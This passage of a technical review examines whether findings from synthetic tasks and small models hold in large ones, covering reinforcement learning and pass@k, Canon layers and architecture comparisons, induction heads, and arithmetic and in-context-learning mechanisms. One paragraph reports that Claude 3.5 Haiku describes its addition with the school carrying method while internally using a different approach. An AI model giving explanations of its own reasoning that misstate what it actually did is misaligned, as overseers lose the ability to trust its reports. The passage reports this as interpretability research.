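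This advantage depends on the budget and the measure. With at least 8.4 billion tokens' worth of computation, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. The comparison also equalizes computation but not information, since mid-training gives the model complete worked solutions to problems at the edge of its competence. A generator produces these solutions automatically, but for real problems, people or another model would have to write them.

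Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. This raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on the hardest problems and reduced structural errors in the solutions. Rewarding steps is one way to address the iGSM solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps, but it works only where a program can check the steps.

### Explaining conflicting results

Studies of pretrained models had reached opposite conclusions about reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt (pass@1), but that the base models caught up when allowed enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely. In the string-operation experiments discussed in the section on DataAlchemy, Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning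 can teach new combinations of known skills.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both results are right, because the studies tested different ranges of difficulty. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining covers well, so there was little room for pass@k to rise at large *k*. Yuan and colleagues used tasks that pretraining hardly covers. This explanation is plausible because the small-model experiment reproduces both outcomes just by changing the difficulty of the problems. But the experiment doesn't show that coverage explains why the original studies' results differed, because nobody knows exactly what those models were pretrained on.

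### Tests on pretrained models

Several studies from 2026 test parts of this account. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that both patterns occur in larger models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell below the base model's. On BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

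The fall in pass@1024 goes beyond what happened in the small model, where pass@128 on familiar problems stayed level. To see how pass@1024 can fall while pass@1 rises, suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 1%. Its pass@1 is 25.5%, and its pass@1024 is almost 100%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@1024 drops to 50%. Cheng and colleagues found signs that Qwen's range of solutions had narrowed in this way, with the average number of different strategies per question falling from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though more attempts might have revealed it.

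These results support the idea that pass@k can rise at large *k* when a model starts out weak. They don't test the advice to train at the edge of competence, because Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty of the training problems. Pass@k also depends on more than coverage. On a set of programming problems, pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether Qwen had trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics and code.

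*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' account predicts this for grade-school problems, because a mathematics model has probably been trained on many of them.

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest large-scale test of the mid-training result in *PRISM*. They gave seven pretrained models with 3 to 24 billion parameters a mid-training stage of about 27 billion tokens. For three of the models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and science rose from 7–11 to 21–29. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 30–42. Of the four models given reinforcement learning without mid-training, three stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics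 competition.

One comparison resembles the experiment with school problems. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model scored 53% on a graduate-level science test if its mid-training had included science as well as mathematics and code, and 36% if science had been left out. Adding science to the reinforcement learning stage instead made almost no difference. However, the mid-trained models received more training than the others, so these results don't show that mid-training is the better use of a fixed training budget.

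Runwal and colleagues also report that Granite learned to solve coding problems it had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. But Granite may already have been able to solve some of these problems, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

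Qu ran the most controlled test, using three small pretrained models and two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, starting again at 0 after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu fine-tuned the models on different examples, then used reinforcement learning on problems that require two to four operations. The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, in percent:

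| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |
| Moving only, plus 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |

In the first row, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly but solved no test problem in 64 attempts. Only Gemma improved with reinforcement learning. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once beforehand, which was apparently enough for it to start improving.

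Two of Qu's models had both basic skills but learned nothing from reinforcement learning. This changes part of Zhang and colleagues' account, which says that reinforcement learning can combine basic skills once a model has them. In Qu's experiments, learning depended on whether the model ever produced a complete solution. The last row also supports this. Those models almost always failed when asked to add 3 on its own, but they sometimes did it correctly within a longer problem, and reinforcement learning built on that.

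Qu's models are pretrained, but the task is still artificial. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) moves closer to ordinary training by applying reinforcement learning at several points during the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. According to Qu's summary, this could improve results at large *k* as well as pass@1, whereas fine-tuning before reinforcement learning tended only to make existing solutions more likely. The order of the stages therefore seems to matter, as well as the difficulty of the problems. The full experiment would require pretraining several large models on controlled corpora, so that their coverage is known, and then varying the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning.

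### From generated problems to real questions

Kabra and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on generated problems can also improve a pretrained model's answers to real questions. They trained Qwen and Phi models on problems from four sources. The most surprising result came from GSM-Infinite, where practice at arithmetic improved answers to questions about Wikipedia articles.

Some of the improvement could come from learning to put answers in the required format. To check this, Kabra and colleagues trained models with a reward for the format alone. The table shows scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from two articles, where 1 is a perfect score:

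| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Trained on GSM-Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

For a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the format reward alone raised the score from 0.02 to 0.43. Kabra and colleagues accept that format explains part of this model's improvement, but attribute all of the Qwen3 models' gains to a better ability to combine facts. That conclusion is convincing for the smaller Qwen3 model. But for the larger one, the format reward produced more than half of the gain on HotpotQA, and the remaining difference is close to the margin of error.

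The written steps provide better evidence. On two other sets of questions, whose intermediate answers were known, the steps contained more of these answers as training went on, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. The scores don't show whether the models learned a new skill or used an existing one more reliably. Determining this would require a comparison at large *k*.

The gains were less consistent for models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Kabra and colleagues suggest that this may be because limited memory forced them to use worse training settings. A gain in one family of models also may not appear in another. Cheng and colleagues, who trained on ordinary mathematics problems rather than generated ones, found that the same training data often moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores on tasks outside mathematics in opposite directions.

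## Choosing an architecture on synthetic tasks

An architecture is the design of a model's layers, as distinct from the parameters the model learns. Developers want to know which design learns best before they pay for a full training run, which only requires a ranking. Allen-Zhu ranked designs on generated tasks, mostly using models of roughly 100 million parameters or fewer. He then pretrained several designs on natural text, at up to 8 billion parameters, to test whether the ranking held.

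### Differences smaller than chance

At the scale universities can afford, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, chance can hide the difference between two architectures. When Allen-Zhu pretrained the same architecture with different random seeds, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on a test of retrieving facts from documents. Scores for different architectures typically differed by 1 to 2 points.

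His alternative is a set of five generated tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links that appear in random order |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a workable order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorize invented biographies after seeing each one 100 times |
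| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Work out nested sums modulo 23 from memorized arithmetic tables |
| Lano | Language structure | Write sequences of symbols that obey a hidden grammar |

A small Depo problem looks like this:

> B→E, C→A, A→D, E→C, D→B  
> Which item comes three steps after A?

The links lead from A to D, then B, then E, so the answer is E. The real problems have either up to 375 items and up to 8 steps, or up to 125 items with longer names and up to 16 steps. Training includes every number of steps from one up, so the model can learn short chains before long ones.

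Allen-Zhu gives four rules for designing such tasks. One is that they shouldn't be as shallow as copying text, which even a tiny network can learn. Another is that the model should answer without written steps, because these would turn Depo into a series of single lookups. A third is that the skill should matter in practice, which excludes adding ten-digit numbers, since a chatbot can use a calculator for that.

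The remaining rule is not to rank designs by length generalization, which varies a lot with the random seed and the order of the training data. Some methods that help with long inputs also hurt performance at ordinary lengths. ALiBi, which makes attention favour nearby tokens, is one of his examples. He therefore tests models on the largest problems in the training range. This is sensible advice for comparing designs, but length generalization can still help identify the procedure a model has learned, as it did with LEGO.

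He trains each design on the same data for the same number of steps, trying several learning rates and, for most tasks, four model sizes and three difficulty levels. The results measure how fast a design learns a skill, so a design that fails might succeed with more training. On Capo, for example, most differences between designs disappear if the model sees each biography 1,000 times.

### What a Canon layer does

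These experiments led to Canon layers, which mix each token's activations with those of the three tokens before it. If *hₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, a Canon layer replaces it with

$$h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}.$$

Here *i* counts back from the current token, each *wᵢ* is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose one activation is 2 at the current token and 1, 4 and 0 at the three previous tokens, most recent first. With weights of 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the new value is 2 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 3.5. The name comes from the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody after a delay.

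The layer can go in four places: before attention (A), inside attention (B), before the feed-forward block (C), and inside that block (D). In a transformer with billions of parameters, using all four increases the total by about 0.1%. The convolution in LEGO attention mixes neighbouring tokens in a similar way.

This might help because attention no longer has to copy information between neighboring tokens. If a text mentions "Ana Silva" and later "Ana" again, the model has to find the first mention to predict "Silva" after the second "Ana". The activations at the first "Ana" can't contain the next word, because they depend only on that token and earlier ones. One attention layer therefore has to copy "Ana" to the position of "Silva", where a later layer can find it. A Canon layer does this copying without attention. On a simple test with 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed at least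 128 activations per token to succeed, but 16 were enough with Canon layers.

### Gains on the generated tasks

On the 8-step version of Depo, an ordinary transformer scored almost zero on four-step questions, while one with Canon layers scored above 50% on eight-step questions. Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers increased reasoning depth overall by a factor of two to four. They also let the model handle Brevo and Mano problems about 30% larger at the same accuracy, and raised its knowledge capacity by 10 to 15%.

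Saving one attention layer can't explain a gain of that size. Canon layers in only the first block produced a small part of it, and in some runs they changed how fast the model learned longer questions but not one-step questions. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a model learns one step, then two, then three, and must keep adjusting what it learned earlier. Canon layers give those adjustments a direct route to earlier tokens. The learning curves are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

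Canon layers had an even larger effect on transformers without positional encoding. Most current transformers use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates parts of the activations by an angle that depends on the token's position. With neither RoPE nor Canon layers, the small models scored close to zero on the reasoning tasks. With Canon layers alone, they roughly matched models that had both, and did slightly better on Depo. The best combination applied RoPE to only a quarter of the activations.

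Linear models are a cheaper alternative to transformers. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, they keep a memory *S* of fixed size and update it as they read. Gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN) use these updates:

$$\text{GLA: } S_t = S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

$$\text{GDN: } S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

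GLA and GDN both shrink the old memory by a factor α and then store a value *v* under a key *k*. GLA adds the new value directly, while GDN first reads the value already stored under *k* and adds only a correction, scaled by β. A third design, Mamba2, uses a more elaborate update.

Canon layers raised GLA's reasoning depth from one step to four, and GLA then matched or outperformed Mamba2. Mamba2 already contains a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and removing it reduced Mamba2 to the level of plain GLA. Most of Mamba2's advantage over plain GLA therefore came from the convolution, though people reading earlier comparisons could easily have attributed it to the memory update.

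With Canon layers in every design, transformers could still follow chains two to four times as long as linear models could, while linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu attributes linear models' failures on longer chains to small errors in storing and retrieving links, which add up over several steps. Lack of memory doesn't explain the failures, because a Depo problem with 75 items contains less than 1,700 bits of information, and the small Mamba2 model's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers.

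### The same designs on natural text

He first checked these results at the scale typical of university research, where most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Transformers with and without Canon layers scored about the same. Only the largest effects were detectable, such as the gain from adding Canon layers to models without positional encoding.

The follow-up used at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus. Allen-Zhu trained each configuration at two or three learning rates, which matters because poorly tuned baselines often exaggerate gains. He cites work by Wen and colleagues, who found that new training algorithms said to save 29 to 50% of training saved at most 9% against a well-tuned baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. The table compares the main findings across scales:

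| Finding on generated tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Too close to tell | Largely holds |
| Linear models are worse at retrieval | Visible, but less convincing | Holds |
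| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | Every model guesses | Nearly every model guesses |

Canon layers raised transformers' average score on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense by 0.8 to 1.5 points. At the same model size and number of training tokens, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer training tokens to match the final score of the one without them on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The saving was 25% to 37% in the other settings and did not tend to shrink as models grew.

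The architectures' ranking held, but a model that can follow chains two to four times as long on Depo is only about a point better on ordinary benchmarks. The large transformers with Canon layers also used RoPE for only a quarter of the activations, and no large run tested the two changes separately, so the gain can be attributed only to the combination.

Among linear models, GDN led GLA by up to 1.1 points without the extra Canon layers. With them, the two were within 0.3 points of each other at every size and had almost the same training losses. The large runs used improved versions of both models. Allen-Zhu suspects that GDN's correction step mostly does what a Canon layer does, which is to make the last few tokens easier to use. That would explain the near tie, but two components can raise the same scores for different reasons, and GDN kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters.

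Two of the small-model conclusions look weaker at scale. GLA's saving in tokens fell from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion, so it may shrink further in larger models. The small-model study also concluded that adding Canon layers never hurts, but adding them to Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters lowered its MMLU score by about 2 points.

### Finding a birth year

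The linear models' weakness at retrieval did not show up on standard benchmarks. With Canon layers, GLA and GDN beat transformers on the 13-benchmark average, which is consistent with their greater capacity for knowledge. Allen-Zhu therefore wrote a simpler test, in which the prompt contains five people's birth years scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text and the model must give one person's year.

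Without the extra text, every model was nearly perfect. With 500 tokens of it, transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model at 8 billion parameters scored 68%, and both transformers of that size stayed above 97%. Most of this gap had not shown up on a common retrieval test that hides a "special magic number" in the text, probably because such an odd sentence stands out.

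With 4,000 tokens of extra text in this test, transformers with 1.3 billion parameters scored 93% with Canon layers and 40% without them. Part of the gain is probably length generalization from the reduced use of RoPE, because the full prompt can exceed the 4,096 tokens these models saw in training.

In a two-step version, the prompt contains three people's birth years and, for three more people, only the name of someone in the first group who shares their birth year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The problem is seven sentences long. Guessing among the three years is right 33% of the time, and nearly every model scored within 5 points of that. Allen-Zhu concludes that no design reliably beats guessing at this scale.

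The 8-billion-parameter transformers are a partial exception, scoring about 50%. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so this isn't luck, and the difference is in the direction expected from the small-model results. It is still weak evidence of two-step reasoning, because a model that had only learned to rule out one of the three years would also score 50%. Adding 500 tokens of extra text removed most of the advantage.

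Later commercial models answer much harder questions without writing out steps, so the failure depends on scale and training. Allen-Zhu advises developers to include simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. The 64 runs don't test this advice because they all used the same corpus.

### Predicting loss, and evidence from other groups

Poli and colleagues tried to choose architectures with synthetic tasks in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024). Their framework, MAD, treats small tasks such as recall as "unit tests", a programmer's term for quick checks of one component. They found that a design's scores on these tasks correlated with how well it scaled, meaning how its prediction error on text fell with more training computation.

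The two programmes disagree about what a synthetic task should predict. Allen-Zhu has good reason to distrust prediction error as a measure of reasoning. In his runs at 8 billion parameters, every linear model predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain transformer but was worse at finding a birth year in 500 tokens. Even if a set of tasks predicted error on text perfectly, a researcher using it could therefore still choose a model that is bad at retrieval. Allen-Zhu also considers pure recall too shallow for a synthetic task, although one-step recall separated his pretrained models most clearly.

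*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* also warns against comparing designs at equal parameter counts or equal amounts of data, because one design may need more computation per training step. For example, the first implementation of Canon layers made each step about 13% slower, which would turn a 30% saving in tokens into a saving of about 20% in training time. A faster version that Allen-Zhu wrote later added only 2 to 3% to the time per step in a test on a model with 4 billion parameters.

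Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) did match computation in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*. They studied convolutions that closely resemble Canon layers but have weights that change with the input. They estimate that an ordinary transformer would need 1.33 times as much computation to match one with these convolutions inside attention, and 1.6 times as much to match one with them after every linear layer. The convolutions also improved Mamba2 and GDN. This is the best outside support for the general idea that mixing neighbouring tokens helps, although it isn't a replication of Canon layers.

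The documentation of Forgather, a software project, describes a direct but tiny replication. On simple children's stories, Canon layers lowered the prediction error of a 4-million-parameter transformer from 1.301 to 1.226, with RoPE unchanged. Removing RoPE raised the error by 1% with Canon layers and by 5% without them. Both results agree with Allen-Zhu's, but the model with Canon layers processed 22% fewer tokens per second.

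Much larger models now contain similar components. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that applies short convolutions inside attention and to the outputs of each layer's two parts. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives Allen-Zhu's reason for using them, which is that they free attention from local work. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that the release doesn't compare Inkling with a version without the convolutions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contribute.

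## Mechanisms found in small models and looked for in large ones

In the last section's example, a transformer predicts "Silva" after the second "Ana" by finding the first "Ana" and copying what came next. Two attention heads working together can do this. Researchers found the pair in tiny models and then looked for it in large ones. Others have done the same for the mechanisms small transformers use to add numbers and to learn a rule from examples in a prompt. The copying heads clearly exist in large models. For addition, researchers have found only part of the small-model mechanism, and for learning from examples, there is little evidence that the mechanism carries over.

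### Copying with induction heads

If token B came after token A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each token's activations. The induction head attends to a position where the preceding token matches the current one, then raises the probability of the token at that position. This works for any A and B, even random tokens.

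Researchers at Anthropic first found induction heads in two-layer models that had attention but no feed-forward blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Even the smallest models were trained on web pages, books and code, so the extrapolation here is from small models to large ones, not from generated data to natural text.

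In all the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models improved at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

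Olsson and colleagues also have causal evidence for small models. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, barely got better at using earlier text during training. They did improve when each head could also mix in information from the preceding token, much as a Canon layer does.

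The researchers didn't remove heads from the larger models, so their evidence for those models is mostly a correlation in time, based on about 15 snapshots per model. They note that other combinations of heads might form in the same period and matter more in large models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some induction heads did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. The researchers couldn't work out how these heads work.

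They also saw signs that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, copies in a second way. An early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Two models can therefore both have heads that behave like induction heads but work by different mechanisms.

Later studies of small models describe more precisely how the heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a two-layer transformer's accuracy on a generated task stayed near 50%, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads appeared. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time the heads take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the prompt's length. Neither result shows how much a large model relies on these heads. The answer may depend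 on whether researchers measure how much better the model predicts later text or how well it learns a new task from a few examples.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like the model that learned two-step facts, it fitted its training data long before it learned to solve new problems, which took about 10,000 passes through the data.

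The method the model learned resembles a clock with 113 hours. Each number is an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. One hour is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. These add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees. That is the angle for 37, the correct answer, since 100 + 50 = 150 and 150 − 113 = 37.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two standard identities:

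$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is the number of turns the hand makes while counting from 0 to 113 (1 in the example). The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single clock can't separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. The table compares the correct answer to 100 + 50 with a wrong answer that looks almost perfect on the first clock, if all five count equally:

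| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 (wrong) | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output scores. Predictions got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, while removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the prediction error by 70%. Both results would be hard to explain if the network mainly used some other method.

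They also used the five frequencies to follow the circuit through training. It formed gradually while accuracy on new problems was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

Even small networks don't all add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. Mechanisms can also look more different than they are. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messier method involving every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the wrong choice of analysis. Multiplication becomes addition when the numbers are written as powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) gives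 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the clocks reappeared.

### Addition in pretrained models

People rarely add modulo 113, so a pretrained model has no obvious use for such a clock. But a clock with ten hours would track the last digit of ordinary numbers, which repeats every ten.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar in three pretrained models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models correctly added two numbers from 0 to 99 between 77% and 98% of the time. Each number's activations fit a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at 6 and 59 at 9. Adding their angles gives one and a half turns, which points to 5, the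 last digit of 95.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with one number changed, then replaced the changed number's activations with the helix for the original number. If the helix carries the information GPT-J uses, the score of the original answer should rise. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix to represent the numbers it adds. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less.

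The evidence that GPT-J rotates the helix is weaker. In the middle layers, a helix for the sum appears at the end of the problem, and later layers read the answer from it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the step that applies the trigonometric identities. A model that had memorized that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5 could also produce the right angle for the sum. The helix explained Llama's answers less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that rotation may be one of several methods the models use.

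Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion after studying two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3. They examined individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward block. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of its arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one might respond because the first number is even, and another because the result lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron makes some answers slightly more likely, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

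They tested it by switching off neurons whose patterns matched a given problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. They also followed Pythia through training and found that the heuristics accumulated gradually. At every stage they examined, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They saw no sign of one method replacing another, the way rotation had replaced memorization in the small network. However, they couldn't study the earliest part of training, when Pythia was still bad at arithmetic.

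The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle that repeats every 2, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J do follow the helix's periods. But in the rotation account, the model then builds a representation of the whole sum and reads the answer from it, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules that each promote certain answers. They consider the periodic features only part of the mechanism. Neither study traces every step from the two numbers to the answer.

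Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add numbers by combining an approximate method with an exact one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation is the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The company cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

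The most convincing similarity between the small network and the pretrained models is that both represent numbers by their position in a repeating cycle. GPT-J's cycles differ from the small network's because they suit decimal numbers. Pretrained models also have to represent roughly how large a sum is, because the cycles alone don't distinguish 50 from 150, which share the same position in all four of GPT-J's cycles. Modular addition doesn't require this, since the answer starts again at 0 when it reaches the modulus. A researcher who knew only the small network would have had good reason to look for cyclic representations in pretrained models, but could easily have missed these differences.

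### Learning a rule from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), then the number 3, and the model has to give the number paired with 3. If the rule has the form *y* = *Wx*, then *W* is 2 and the answer is 6. This is a simple case of linear regression, and transformers trained on many such prompts learn to solve new ones.

One way to find *W* is gradient descent. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error on the *N* examples:

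$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The step size η controls how large each adjustment is. With η = 0.2 and *W* starting at 0, the first step gives *W* = (0.2/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3. The second step raises *W* to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Further steps bring the prediction closer to 6.

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention layer can carry out such a step. Starting from *W* = 0, the prediction for a new number *x* after one step is

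$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\,x).$$

This adds up the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its *xᵢ* matches the new *x*. Attention computes the same kind of sum if we leave out the softmax, a function that turns the weights into positive numbers that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out suitable parameters by hand, then trained transformers on regression problems and found that the learned parameters matched the hand-built ones.

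Shen and colleagues object that this training directly rewarded learning from examples. They also argue that the hand-built parameters are very different from those of a real model. At the scale of the pretrained model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the construction's attention matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer values near zero. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a pretrained model would obtain that number.

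The comparison of zeros has two weaknesses. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, so the individual matrices needn't be full of zeros. A large model could also use a few heads to implement the construction and the rest for other things. Training did lead small transformers to the hand-built solution, so the weak point is what they were trained on, rather than whether training can find such parameters.

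Another objection is that the order of the examples shouldn't matter if a model uses the update above, which adds up the errors. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed substantially. They changed more than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the examples in different orders, even with versions of gradient descent for which order matters. LLaMA therefore can't be carrying out this update exactly. It might still approximate it, because a transformer also processes the positions of the examples.

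For their main test, the researchers compared LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt to copies fine-tuned on the same examples. They used four text-classification datasets and up to eight examples, and fine-tuned either the whole model or part of one layer. The two ways of learning differed on all three measures:

- **Accuracy.** The model usually did better with examples in the prompt. On AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.
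- **Token overlap.** This is the share of the ten most likely next tokens that two models have in common. It was lower between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders.
- **Similarity of probabilities.** This compares the probabilities that two models give to the tokens they share. It showed the same pattern.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are less informative about von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that attention updates a small regression model represented in the activations, because fine-tuning LLaMA's parameters for 200 passes through the examples is a very different process. Shen and colleagues tried to test something closer to that proposal by fine-tuning only part of a layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the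 model where such an update might happen.

On the last two measures, most pairs of copies that the researchers had fine-tuned with different settings also had little overlap. Two models that had both learned by gradient descent would therefore fail this test of whether they learn in the same way. The researchers rightly conclude only that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

Theoretical work has since identified more methods that attention could carry out. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) concerns a variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradient before each step. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reviews proofs that transformers can also carry out other standard methods, including least squares, which calculates the best *W* directly. It questions whether ordinary self-attention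 is suitable for learning from examples in general and proposes an extended version. This work is mainly about which methods a transformer can carry out, rather than which ones LLaMA uses.

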